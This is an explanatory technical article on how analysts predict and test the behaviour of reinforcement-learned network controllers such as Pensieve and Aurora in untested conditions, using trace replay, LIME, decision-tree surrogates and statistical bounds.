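# Predicting how learned network controllers behave in untested conditions

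## Learned network controllers and what counts as an untested condition

A learned network controller is a neural network that uses recent measurements to repeatedly choose a setting in a computer network, such as the bit rate of a video or the speed at which a sender transmits data. It replaces a hand-written rule. Developers train it by letting it try settings, usually in a simulated network, scoring the results, and adjusting the neural network's parameters to raise the scores. They do not tell it which setting is right in each situation.

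Developers report that learned controllers outperform hand-written rules on the networks where they tried them. Operators have still been slow to adopt them. In *Cracking Open the Black Box*, Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019) attribute this partly to uncertainty about how the controllers would behave in untested scenarios. Training and testing cover a limited set of conditions, and a controller in service will eventually encounter others, where its behavior is hard to predict reliably.

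### The control loop

Learned network controllers are usually trained by reinforcement learning, a form of scored trial and error. At each time step t, the controller receives an input state, which is a vector of measurements, and its policy maps that state to an action. The network then changes, partly because of the action and partly for unrelated reasons. The controller next receives a new input state and a reward, a number that scores the result. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

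Later rewards matter a good deal in training. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) trained a controller of sending rates with three values of the discount factor γ. The controller learned quickly with γ = 0.99 and eventually reached a reasonable policy with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0, which counts only the immediate reward, it failed to learn a useful policy.

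After training, the policy stays fixed and the reward is no longer used, so the deployed controller only maps measurements to actions. Each action still changes the network, and therefore the controller's next inputs, which engineers call a closed loop.

### Pensieve, which picks video bit rates

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) introduced the controller that later studies have examined most closely. A streaming service cuts a video into chunks, about four seconds long in Pensieve's case, and stores each chunk at several bit rates. The player downloads chunks ahead of time into a buffer, and the picture stalls if the buffer runs empty. Before each download, Pensieve picks a bit rate of 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kbps. The trained policy that Dethise and colleagues inspected almost never picked 1200 or 2850 kbps.

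The controller uses 25 inputs to choose a bit rate. Sixteen are the throughput and download time of each of the last eight chunks. Six are the sizes of the next chunk at each bit rate. The other three are the previous bit rate, the amount of video in the buffer and the number of chunks left. The output is a set of six probabilities, one per bit rate. Dethise and colleagues describe a player that draws the bit rate at random according to those probabilities. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (Zangooei, Weil and colleagues, 2026) treats the controller as always taking the most probable bit rate, which it describes as common practice in deployment. Anyone predicting the controller's behaviour needs to know which method it uses, because a random draw can lead to different actions from the same input state.

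The reward is a score for quality of experience, or QoE. For a video of N chunks it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − µ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Here Rₙ is the bit rate of chunk n, and q(Rₙ) is the quality a viewer perceives at that rate. In the simplest version, q(R) is R in Mbps. Tₙ is how many seconds the picture stalls while chunk n downloads. Its weight µ is 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels the quality score of a chunk at the highest bit rate. The last sum penalizes every change in quality between neighbouring chunks, up or down. Mao and colleagues also trained policies on two other choices of q, one of which strongly favours high-definition video. These call for different strategies, so a finding about one trained Pensieve may not hold for another.

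To illustrate these terms, suppose the buffer holds four seconds of video, the network carries a steady 1.5 Mbps, and a controller picks bitrates of 1.2, 2.85 and then 0.75 Mbps for three chunks. In Pensieve's training simulator, a chunk's download time is its size divided by the throughput. The buffer shrinks by that amount during the download, then grows by four seconds when the chunk finishes.

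| Chunk | Bit rate (Mbps) | Size (megabits) | Download time (s) | Stall (s) | Buffer afterwards (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.85 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The quality term is 1.2 + 2.85 + 0.75 = 4.80. The stall penalty is 4.3 × 2.8 = 12.04, and the penalty for the two quality changes is 1.65 + 2.10 = 3.75. The total score is 4.80 − 12.04 − 3.75 = −10.99. A controller that stayed at 1.2 Mbps throughout would have caused no stall or quality change and scored 3.60.

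### Aurora, which sets sending rates

Congestion control is the task of deciding how fast a sender should transmit without directly measuring the capacity of the path or the other traffic on it. Aurora, a controller by Jay and colleagues, divides time into short intervals, holds the sending rate constant within each, and computes three statistics from the acknowledgments. The latency ratio is the current average delay divided by the lowest average delay so far on that connection. The latency gradient is the rate at which delay changes. The acknowledgment ratio is the number of packets acknowledged divided by the number sent, though the original design uses the inverse. Each input state contains these statistics for several recent intervals. Jay and colleagues found that two intervals eventually worked about as well as ten, and Zangooei and colleagues use three, which makes nine inputs.

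The policy's output is a number a, which changes the previous sending rate x as follows:

- if a ≥ 0, the new rate is x × (1 + αa)
- if a < 0, the new rate is x / (1 − αa)

The constant α is 0.025 and damps oscillation. An action of 2 raises a rate of 10 Mbps to 10.5 Mbps, and an action of −2 then returns it to exactly 10 Mbps. If a = 1 at every step, the rate doubles in about 28 steps.

Aurora's reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. At 500 packets per second, 0.1 seconds of latency and 1% loss, the reward is 5000 − 100 − 20 = 4880. Raising the loss to 5% subtracts another 80, which eight more packets per second would offset. The reward sets no limit on loss, so an operator who cannot tolerate 5% loss has to state that limit separately.

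Four other controllers recur in the research. Sage is a congestion controller that maps 69 measurements to an adjustment of its sending rate. Orca (Abbasloo, Yen and Chao, 2020) also controls congestion, combining a conventional algorithm with a learned policy that periodically corrects it. CMARS divides a mobile network's radio capacity among groups of users, each with its own service agreement, and is designed to meet those agreements with as little capacity as possible. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) uses the name Park for a controller that assigns each incoming request to one of several servers without information about how busy the servers really are.

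### Three kinds of untested condition

A condition can be new to a controller because of the combination of its inputs, the order of events, or how the network works. These three overlap in practice, but they need different tests.

**New combinations of inputs.** Every input can be within its usual range while the combination is one that no test has produced. The test set of Mao and colleagues holds a little over 30 hours of network traces, which are sequences of network conditions such as bandwidth over time. At one decision per four-second chunk, 30 hours is about 27,000 decisions. Even classifying the buffer and each of the sixteen history inputs only as "low" or "high" gives 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations, so most of them must be missing from the test set.

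Many of the missing combinations, however, could never occur. A chunk's size equals throughput multiplied by download time, so 4 Mbps for ten seconds would imply a chunk of 40 megabits, and Pensieve's largest chunks are about 17 megabits. Hè and colleagues describe a similar case for Sage, in which a link with no congestion has a high delivery rate and massive packet loss from a full queue. Varying the inputs one at a time easily produces such states, and a controller's response to them has little bearing on its behaviour in service.

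**New sequences of conditions.** A controller can meet familiar values in an unfamiliar order. Mao and colleagues took 1,000 traces from American broadband measurements and 1,000 from phones on Norwegian buses and trains, each 320 seconds long. They kept only traces whose average throughput was below 6 Mbps and whose minimum was above 0.2 Mbps, which excludes a phone that loses its signal in a tunnel. The set also leaves out most orderings of ordinary values, because even three levels of bandwidth across the 48 chunks of the test video give 3⁴⁸ possible sequences, or about 8 × 10²².

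Most new sequences may well be harmless. Mao and colleagues trained one version of Pensieve only on artificial traces and tested it on real ones. Its average QoE was within 1.6% to 10.8% of that achieved by the version trained on real traces. This is good evidence about typical sessions but much weaker evidence about rare ones, since an average can stay high even when a few sessions are very bad.

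A network can be an untested condition because it works differently from the training simulator. Aurora trained on links with delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds, and it performed poorly when Jay and colleagues ran it on an emulated link with a 1-millisecond delay. They attribute this to the processing of real packets, which added about a millisecond of noise that the simulator lacked. An extra millisecond raises the latency ratio from 1 to 1.02 on a 50-millisecond path, but from 1 to 2 on a 1-millisecond path, as if a long queue had formed.

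Aurora was trained on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, yet it used nearly all the capacity of links from 1 to 128 Mbps. This is probably because its inputs are ratios and gradients, which Jay and colleagues chose so that they would vary little between links. A fast link can therefore produce much the same inputs as a slow one. This means that how far a new network's bandwidth or latency falls outside the training range is a poor guide to how much the policy's inputs will differ from those it saw in training.

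Aurora's training also leaves out other traffic, which is a larger omission. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes the training scenarios as having a single sender, a single receiver and a single link. On a shared link, the capacity left for Aurora depends on how other senders react to its rate, and the training scenarios have no other senders. Research on this problem continues, and *Fair-Aurora* (2026) compares ways of making such controllers share a link fairly.

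Pensieve's simulator also leaves out slow-start restart, in which TCP, the protocol that carries most video, may drop to a low speed after an idle pause and build up again. A player with a full buffer triggers this by pausing between downloads. Mao and colleagues tested the effect on an emulated 6 Mbps link with four players, each requesting a single fixed bit rate. Players with lower bit rates got less throughput per chunk. With slow-start restart switched off, every player got the full 6 Mbps, as the simulator assumes. A provider can match that assumption by switching slow-start restart off on its servers. If the provider leaves it on, Pensieve's choice of bit rate affects the measured throughput, which never happened in training.

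### Sensible decisions and poor sessions

Slow-start restart also shows how reasonable decisions can add up to a poor session. Suppose a cautious controller requests the highest bit rate that does not exceed the throughput of the last download. The link carries 6 Mbps, the buffer is full and the controller is requesting 4.3 Mbps. Because the player pauses between chunks, each download starts slowly and the measured throughput is, say, 4.8 Mbps. That is high enough for the controller to keep requesting 4.3 Mbps.

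Now competing traffic cuts the throughput to 3.5 Mbps for about twelve seconds, and the controller drops to 2.85. When the link recovers, the buffer is full again and the pauses resume, but the chunks are now smaller and spend more of their download time at the low starting speed. Suppose the measured throughput is now 4.2 Mbps. The rule excludes 4.3 and selects 2.85, which produces another measurement of 4.2, and this repeats until the video ends. (The figures 4.8 and 4.2 are invented, but Mao and colleagues measured a difference in this direction.) Each decision looks reasonable on its own, yet a twelve-second disturbance leaves the viewer with about a third less quality than the link could deliver for the rest of the session. A controller that also considered its full buffer could escape this loop, and Pensieve does have the buffer among its inputs. Whether a given trained policy uses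 it this way is a question about its behavior over many steps.

An operator deciding whether to deploy a learned controller therefore needs to know whether it will ever make an unacceptable decision, such as requesting 4300 kbps with an empty buffer on a slow network. The operator also needs to know how much performance the controller could lose over a whole session, compared with what the network allowed.

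The question about single decisions concerns only the policy, and researchers can sometimes settle it by formal proof. Lost performance also depends on the network, so a low QoE doesn't prove that the controller is at fault, because every controller will stall on a network that carries almost nothing. Hè and colleagues therefore measure regret, the gap between the best performance achievable on a trace and the controller's performance on it. In the three-chunk example, the controller scored −10.99 and staying at 1.2 Mbps would have scored 3.60, so the regret is at least 3.60 − (−10.99) = 14.59.

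Checks on a controller's decisions do not always show how well it will perform. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy with a constant output can pass checks on how its decisions respond to changing inputs and still be useless. For example, a video player that always requests 300 kbps never chooses too high a bitrate, but on a 6 Mbps link it gets a reward of 0.3 per chunk when 4.3 was possible. Conversely, requesting a 4.3 Mbps chunk on a 1.5 Mbps network looks reckless because the download takes about 11.5 seconds, but it causes no stall if the buffer holds 30 seconds of video.

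## Inspecting a controller's decisions on recorded traces

The simplest way to study a learned controller is to replay recorded traces and log its decisions. Dethise and colleagues did this in 2019 with Pensieve, using the trained policy and 142 test traces supplied by its developers. They streamed one 48-chunk video over each trace in a simulator and compared the resulting 6,816 decisions with what someone who knows video streaming would expect. Later researchers took up several of the questions they raised.

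Much of Pensieve's behavior was reassuring. Its bit rate rose and fell with the network's throughput and tended to be higher when the buffer was fuller. Other results were harder to explain.

### Two bit rates that Pensieve almost never picks

Averaged over all decisions, Pensieve gave 750 kbps a probability of 47% and 4300 kbps a probability of 3%. The available bandwidth was often close to 1200 or 2850 kbps, the two rates that Pensieve almost never picked. To see what it did instead, Dethise and colleagues built a synthetic trace with a constant bandwidth of 1200 kbps. Pensieve switched back and forth between the neighbouring rates, 750 and 1850 kbps.

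At a throughput of 1.2 Mbps, a four-second chunk encoded at 750 kbps downloads in 2.5 seconds, so the buffer gains 1.5 seconds. A chunk at 1850 kbps takes about 6.2 seconds, so the buffer loses 2.2. A controller that picks 750 kbps for roughly three chunks in five and 1850 kbps for the rest keeps its buffer steady and averages 1200 kbps. Each switch between the two rates incurs a QoE penalty of 1.1 for the change in quality.

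Dethise and colleagues measured how much reward the controller loses by not using the 1200 and 2850 kbps bit rates. They ran it on constant-bandwidth traces from 300 to 4300 kbps in steps of 50, with 4,800 decisions on each, and compared its average reward with that of an ideal controller whose bit rate always equals the bandwidth. The loss stayed below 0.15 per decision on every trace and was no larger near 1200 and 2850 kbps than elsewhere. At 1200 kbps, a loss below 0.15 means the controller switched bit rates at most once in about seven chunks. The researchers conjecture that training dropped the two rates because doing without them reduces the reward no more than the limited choice of rates does at other bandwidths.

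That comparison somewhat favors Pensieve. At a bandwidth of 1500 kbps, every controller loses something because no available rate matches the bandwidth. At exactly 1200 kbps, a controller that held the 1200 kbps rate would lose nothing, so whatever Pensieve loses there is avoidable.

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) repeats the probe with a longer video of 1,000 seconds, or 250 chunks. On a 3000 kbps link, which delivers about 2850 kbps of video, Pensieve picked 2850 kbps for one chunk (0.4%). It oscillated between 1850 and 4300 kbps, while three hand-written rules settled on 2850 and achieved a higher QoE. On a 1300 kbps link, Pensieve scored 0.983, below a buffer-based rule at 1.050 but above the other two rules at 0.904 and 0.803. Both studies used a policy from Pensieve's developers, so the second confirms the behaviour of what may be the same neural network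 and is not evidence that other trained controllers behave this way.

It is unclear why the policy behaves this way. Dethise and colleagues suggest that a penalty term used in training may favour policies with fewer actions. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* offers two other explanations. Training may have kept reinforcing four actions that already worked fairly well until the policy stopped choosing the other two, or the policy may never have met similar conditions in training. Adding steady traces to the training set should help only if the policy had not met such conditions. Retraining could distinguish between these explanations, but further observation of the trained policy could not.

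Showing that Pensieve would never pick 1200 kbps requires an argument that covers every input state, which 6,816 decisions do not provide. *Analyzing Learning-Based Networked Systems with Formal Verification* (2021) later used formal proof on properties of this kind, which had previously rested on educated guesses.

### How sure the policy is

Because their player draws each bit rate at random, Dethise and colleagues also checked how much its decisions depend on chance. The most probable bit rate had a probability above 0.95 in 77% of decisions, above 0.8 in 90%, and below 0.5 in fewer than 1%.

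These figures describe single decisions, and the chance of at least one less probable choice grows over a session. If the most probable rate had a probability of 0.95 at each of 48 chunks, about 91% of sessions would include at least one chunk at another rate. A high average can also hide a condition in which the policy consistently gives no rate a high probability. On the constant 3000 kbps link, Pensieve alternated between two rates and gave neither a high probability. A high probability also does not show that a decision is right, because training can lead a policy to assign a high probability to a poor choice.

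### What the test traces covered

Dethise and colleagues compared the average bandwidths of the training and test traces to see whether gaps in training might explain odd behaviour. They call the two distributions similar, with the largest difference at the 70th percentile, which is 1400 kbps in the test set and 1700 kbps in the training set.

Their next sentence contradicts itself. They write that the lowest and highest averages are higher in the test set (550 and 4550 kbps) than in the training set (1200 and 3550 kbps), but 550 is lower than 1200. The 650 kbps gap between the minimums also exceeds the supposed largest difference of 300 kbps. Swapping the two minimums would fix the sentence, but then 70% of the test traces would have averaged between 1200 and 1400 kbps, which is hard to reconcile with a controller that picked 750 kbps almost half the time.

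If the printed numbers are correct, some test traces were slower than any training trace and others were faster. The 6,816 decisions would then include some made in conditions new to the policy. Reporting those traces separately would have given direct, if limited, evidence of how the policy behaves at unfamiliar bandwidths.

### Which inputs matter, according to LIME

Counting decisions shows what a policy did. To find out which of the 25 inputs drove each decision, Dethise and colleagues used LIME, a tool introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016). LIME explains a single prediction of any model by fitting a simple linear model that imitates the original around that case.

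Such explanations can reveal a dependence that is not apparent from test scores. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out data. They used LIME to show that it relied on words unrelated to either subject, such as "Posting". That word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would probably be less accurate on messages from other sources. A network controller could similarly depend on a coincidental pattern in its training traces.

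Dethise and colleagues ran LIME on Pensieve at its default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out what those defaults do with numerical inputs, and LIME's documentation gives the values. For one decision and one bit rate, the procedure is as follows:

1. LIME divides the recorded values of each input into four bins, with a quarter of the values in each.
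2. It generates 5,000 artificial input states. For each input separately, it picks a bin at random and draws a value from that bin.
3. It runs the policy on every artificial state x and notes the probability f(x) of the bit rate.
4. It replaces each artificial state with a row of zeros and ones, where zⱼ = 1 if input j is in the same bin as in the real decision.
5. It fits a linear model β₀ + Σ βⱼzⱼ to the noted probabilities by weighted least squares. An artificial state with k inputs in a different bin has the weight exp(−k / 2ν²), where ν is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs.

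The coefficient βⱼ estimates how much the probability changes when input j is in its actual bin instead of another. For each of the 25 inputs, Dethise and colleagues summed the absolute values of the coefficients over the six bit rates, then scaled the totals to sum to 1.

The previous bit rate had the highest average weight, at 0.377, followed by the buffer at 0.184 and the latest throughput at 0.154. Together, these three inputs account for 71.5% of the total weight. The fourth input, the throughput one chunk earlier, had only 0.028. The ranking is plausible for a controller whose reward penalizes stalls and quality changes.

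Dethise and colleagues interpret a large LIME weight as a sign that small changes in an input are likely to change the decision. LIME's default settings, which sort values into bins, do not support that reading well. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) points out that binning removes the obvious link between LIME's weights and the slope of the function. A small change in the buffer leaves the explanation unchanged if the value stays within its bin, but can change it completely if the value crosses into another.

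LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also gives less local explanations than its name suggests. With 25 inputs, the kernel width ν is 3.75, so an artificial state that falls in a different bin from the real state on every input still has a weight of exp(−25/28.1), or 0.41. A typical artificial state differs in about 19 bins and has a weight of 0.51. The fit therefore draws almost evenly on the whole recorded range of every input, but on nothing beyond that range. It also includes many states that no network could produce, because LIME draws throughput and download time independently.

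These settings may explain two findings about Pensieve. Dethise and colleagues found that the buffer had a distinct weight in each of four ranges: 0–12, 12–16, 16–20 and more than 20 seconds. They interpreted 16–20 seconds, where the buffer had little effect, as Pensieve's target level. They also found that throughput had little weight between 1000 and 1600 kbps, but could not explain why.

Four bins would produce four levels from almost any policy. A low weight in a middle bin is also expected. For example, if the output rises steadily with an input and averages 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the four bins, the coefficients are −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2, because each is the bin's average minus the average of the other three. The middle bins look unimportant even though the slope is the same throughout. Rerunning LIME with ten bins, which its software allows, would be an easy check. If the steps at 12, 16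 and 20 seconds come from the policy, they should not move.

### Hiding the other inputs

Dethise and colleagues checked the weights by running Pensieve again with only the top few inputs intact. At every decision, they replaced each of the other inputs with its average over the test set. With the top three inputs intact and the other 22 replaced, the distribution of QoE was very close to the original. They concluded that a simpler controller with fewer inputs might do as well and would be easier to train.

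Replacing inputs with their averages gives better evidence of which inputs matter than the weights do, because it measures performance over whole sessions in closed loop. If a replaced input had mattered on these traces, QoE should have fallen. The result holds even though the averages created strange input states. The latest throughput could fall to 0.4 Mbps while the last download time stayed at its average, and the number of chunks left never changed, so the policy had no sign that the video was ending.

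This experiment is much weaker evidence about other conditions, since a test cannot show the importance of an input that barely varies in it. All 142 sessions used the same video, so the six inputs for the sizes of the next chunk went through the same 48 sets of values in the same order every time. A film with quiet dialogue and sudden action could have chunks of very different sizes at the same nominal bit rate, and the experiment could not show whether Pensieve would then take the sizes into account. The older throughput measurements may also matter mainly when bandwidth swings in ways that the test traces seldom contain.

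An operator who wants to remove inputs based on this result would benefit from first repeating the test with other videos and rougher traces. Replacing a hidden input with values from another real session, instead of its average, would keep it varying but could still produce impossible combinations of inputs.

### Decisions that stand out

Besides computing averages, an analyst can search a record of decisions for individual cases that seem wrong. Dethise and colleagues marked decisions in which the chosen bit rate differed from the throughput by more than the gap between available rates, and recommended investigating them. Many may be sound, since a full buffer can justify a rate well above the throughput and a nearly empty one a rate well below it. Sorting the marked decisions by buffer level would be a sensible first step.

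Dethise and colleagues were more worried about performance cliffs, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the decision. Their hypothetical example is a controller that reacts to a slight rise in throughput by choosing a bit rate that the network cannot sustain. Comparing bit rate with throughput does not detect cliffs, because a cliff is a large difference between the decisions made in two nearby input states, and the record may contain only one of those states. They acknowledged that the input space is too large to explore fully.

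Dethise and colleagues also note that tools such as LIME explain one decision at a time and do not show where a sequence of decisions goes wrong. They think it reasonable to require that a controller settle down when the network is steady and adapt when it changes, but they knew of no way to guarantee either before deployment and saw no option but to monitor the controller in use. Pensieve arguably fails the first requirement because it switches bit rates on a constant link, at least if settling down means settling on one bit rate.

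### How far a clean record extends

Suppose an operator defines a failure in advance, for example a session with more than ten seconds of stalling, and replays n independent traces without seeing one. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 clean traces it is 1%, and with 142, the size of Pensieve's test set here, it is 2.1%. On a service with a million sessions a day, 2.1% is 21,000 failures. Bringing the bound down to one session in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean traces.

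Here n is the number of traces, not decisions. Using all 6,816 decisions would give a bound of 0.04%, but decisions in one session are not independent, since each affects the inputs to the next. Even traces may not be fully independent if several come from the same bus ride. The bound also holds only if the operator did not use these traces to choose or adjust the policy.

More seriously, the bound covers only sessions drawn from the same distribution as the test traces. Suppose 5% of sessions in service occur under conditions missing from the test set, where the failure rate is unknown. After 300 clean traces, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or about 6%. A million more clean traces from the same source would lower this limit only to about 5%. Past a certain point, the operator gains far more from a few traces recorded under new conditions than from many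 more recorded under familiar ones.

In a small experiment reported in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, a 2021 DeepMind report, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained a neural network to collect a reward in a simulated square room, always placing the reward in the southern quadrant. In test rooms with the same restriction, it succeeded with probability 0.965. When they moved the reward, the probability fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east and 0.230 in the north, a drop that tests with only southern rewards could not have revealed.

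### Observing and intervening

Déletang and colleagues argue that finding what causes a trained system's behaviour requires experiments in which the analyst changes something, because observation alone can leave several causes equally plausible.

Their clearest case is a T-shaped maze with a reward at the end of one arm. In the mazes used to train one neural network, a sand floor always went with a reward on the left and a grass floor with a reward on the right. In such mazes, the network turned left with probability 0.996 when the reward was on the left. When the researchers set the reward's location independently of the floor, that probability fell to 0.536, close to chance, because the network had learned to follow the floor. A second network, trained on all four combinations of floor and reward location, stayed at 0.996, so the two networks differed on this measure only when the reward's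 location was independent of the floor.

Part of the evidence on Pensieve has the same problem. In the recorded decisions, Pensieve chose higher bit rates when the buffer was fuller, but a fast network both fills the buffer and raises the measured throughput. A policy that followed throughput alone could therefore produce the same pattern. To find out whether Pensieve responds to the buffer itself, an analyst has to change the buffer input while holding the other inputs fixed.

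In the 2019 study, Dethise and colleagues intervened on the policy's inputs as well as observing its decisions. They used LIME, which changes inputs and runs the policy on the results, and they also hid some inputs. In addition, they ran Pensieve on constant-bandwidth traces, setting the bandwidth themselves instead of waiting for a moment when it happened to be 1200 kbps. They found that Pensieve switches bitrates even when bandwidth is constant.

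Changing one input isolates its effect on a single decision, but easily produces input states that could never occur. A synthetic trace avoids most of these states because the simulator computes the buffer, throughput and download times together. However, these inputs all change at once, so the trace shows how the whole loop behaves but not which input was responsible. The results also depend on the simulator, and Pensieve's cannot show the effects of slow-start restart.

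The analyst also has to think of the right intervention. Déletang and colleagues could move the reward north because they already suspected that its location mattered. For Pensieve, there are only 81 constant-bandwidth traces from 300 to 4300 kbps in steps of 50. Allowing one change between any two of those levels, after any chunk but the last, gives 304,560 traces, and allowing a second change brings the total to about 560 million. An analyst can run only a small selection of these, and choosing them based on familiar problems will tend to miss unfamiliar ones.

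## Predicting from simplified models and explanations

A simplified model of the controller could cover states that recorded and synthetic traces miss. If a short set of rules made nearly the same decisions as the neural network, an analyst could read the rules to predict what the controller would do in states that no test has produced.

Researchers call such a model a surrogate. Its fidelity is the share of decisions in a stated data set on which it agrees with the controller. A surrogate, or any other explanation, might describe decisions the controller has already made, predict its decisions in new input states, or predict how well the controller will perform on a new network. High fidelity on recorded decisions is direct evidence only that the surrogate describes those decisions well.

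### Fitting a decision tree to a controller

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* introduced Metis, a tool that converts a learned controller into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether the buffer holds more than ten seconds of video. Each path through the questions ends in a leaf, which specifies an action. Metis's developers chose trees partly because many hand-written network rules have a similar structure.

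A tree fitted only to recorded decisions can go wrong once it runs in closed loop. Suppose the controller never lets the buffer fall below ten seconds. The tree copies it imperfectly and requests one chunk that is too large, and the buffer drops to four seconds. The recording contains no example of what to do at four seconds, so the tree's next choice is little better than a guess, and one error can lead to another. Metis deals with this by collecting more data where the tree goes astray:

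1. Run the controller on a set of traces and record each input state with the action it chose.
2. Fit a tree to these pairs.
3. Run the tree in the controller's place. When it strays from the controller's course, let the controller choose the actions from there, and add the new states and choices to the data.
4. Refit the tree, and repeat until it stays close to the controller's course.

An ordinary tree-fitting algorithm treats all errors alike, although some cost far more than others. Metis therefore resamples the data, drawing each pair of state s and action a with a probability

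p(s, a) ∝ V(s) − min Q(s, a′)

where V(s) is the total reward the controller expects from state s, Q(s, a′) is the total if it first takes action a′, and the minimum is over all available actions. The difference is the cost of the worst possible choice. If that cost is 40 points of QoE in one state and 2 in another, the first state is 20 times as likely to enter the new training set. Resampling raised QoE on 73% of traces, with a median gain of 1.5% over all of them.

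The last step is pruning, which removes branches that add little accuracy for their size. Pensieve's tree grew to as many as 1,000 leaves, and pruning cut it to 200.

### How closely the tree follows Pensieve

Metis's tree agreed with Pensieve on 84.3% of decisions. A second tree agreed on 93.6% of decisions with the AuTO system's controller for scheduling long data transfers in a data centre. Both figures come from a non-peer-reviewed appendix to *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems*. The developers do not say which traces they used to measure agreement, or whether the states were new to the trees. The figures therefore support the claim that the trees describe the controllers, but it is unclear how far they apply to new input states.

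With 84.3% agreement, the tree would differ from Pensieve on about seven or eight of the 48 chunks in a session. Yet its average QoE was within 0.6% of Pensieve's, probably because many of the disagreements have little effect on QoE. On a steady 3000 kbps link, for example, Pensieve itself gives neither 1850 nor 4300 kbps a high probability, so the tree may lose very little by picking one when Pensieve picks the other. Resampling also makes the tree's errors less common in states where a wrong choice would lower QoE substantially.

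The tree's first two layers divide the input states by the previous bit rate, which the LIME analysis by Dethise and colleagues also ranked first among the inputs. Metis's developers tested this finding by connecting the previous bit rate directly to the neural network's output layer. After retraining, average QoE on the test set was 5.1% higher. This intervention provides better evidence than the tree alone. However, they report no comparison in which a less important input got the same direct connection, so the gain might come partly from adding a direct connection, whichever input it carries.

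Like Pensieve, the tree also switched between 1850 and 4300 kbps on the 3000 kbps link. It correctly predicted the controller's behavior over many decisions on an artificial trace, which shows more than matching single decisions would. But one steady link is an easy test, and the researchers already knew that Pensieve neglected two bit rates.

### Why fidelity changes with the network

Fidelity is an average over a data set, so it can change even when the controller and the surrogate stay the same. Suppose the buffer is low in 2% of the recorded decisions, and a surrogate decision tree mispredicts the controller in all of those and in no others. Its fidelity is 98%. If an operator then moves the controller to a network where the buffer is low in 30% of decisions, the tree's fidelity falls to 70%.

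| Input states | Agreement | Share of recorded decisions | Share on the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low buffer | 0% | 2% | 30% |
| All others | 100% | 98% | 70% |
| **Fidelity** | | **98%** | **70%** |

The missing 28 points are in low-buffer states, where one oversized chunk stalls the video. These are the states an operator most wants to predict.

A tree with 84.3% fidelity disagrees with the controller on 15.7% of decisions, but that figure doesn't show where the disagreements occur. The tree could disagree with the controller in every state of a particular kind, as long as that kind makes up less than 15.7% of the data. Pruning makes such gaps more likely, because a branch that serves only a few recorded states is likely to be cut. Metis's resampling works against this, but it can only repeat states that are already in the data. Reporting fidelity separately for each range of buffer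 and throughput would show an operator where the tree is unreliable, with almost no extra work.

Hè and colleagues assert, without giving a figure, that surrogates lose fidelity in the rare conditions where the worst failures occur. Their experiment with Indago, a tool that trains a model to predict failures and uses it to search for conditions that cause them, gives some indirect support. On Pensieve, the conditions Indago found had a mean performance gap of 1.29 on a logarithmic scale, barely above the 1.09 of ordinary traces. Conditions drawn at random reached 4.00, and a search that measured regret by running the controller itself reached 4.84. On the original scale, Indago's gap was about 1.6 times the ordinary one, and the random conditions' gap was about 800 times. The experiment doesn't measure a tree's fidelity, because Indago's model predicts failures rather than imitating decisions,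 but it does show that relying on a learned model can steer a search away from the worst failures.

An analyst with access to the controller can find out what it does in a new input state by running the neural network, which takes milliseconds, rather than relying on the surrogate tree. The tree is more useful for choosing which states to test. If one leaf predicts a request for 4300 kbps when the buffer is nearly empty, the analyst can generate a thousand states that belong to that leaf, run the controller on each, and check whether it also requests 4300 kbps.

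Formal proof might remove the dependence on a data set. Zangooei and colleagues note that their method for checking properties over whole ranges of inputs could also compare two policies and find states where their actions differ significantly. Each leaf of a tree covers a range of every input and assigns one action. For a tree with 200 leaves, a solver would have to run 200 checks, each testing whether the controller ever chooses a different action within that leaf's ranges. Whenever it does, the solver would return a specific state where the tree and the controller disagree, although some of these states could not occur in any network.

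The analyst still cannot tell from this how often each state will occur on a new network, because that depends on the network and on the controller's own earlier actions. Collecting traces from the new network and refitting the tree would restore its fidelity there, and Metis can fit the tree in less than a minute. The refitted tree would also imitate any mistakes the controller makes on the new network.

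### Trees that expose shortcuts

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, use decision trees mainly to find reasons to distrust a model. Their tool, Trustee, takes any trained model and its training data and produces a decision tree with a report on possible problems. They developed it for models that detect patterns in network traffic, such as attacks, so their work mostly concerns classification rather than closed-loop control.

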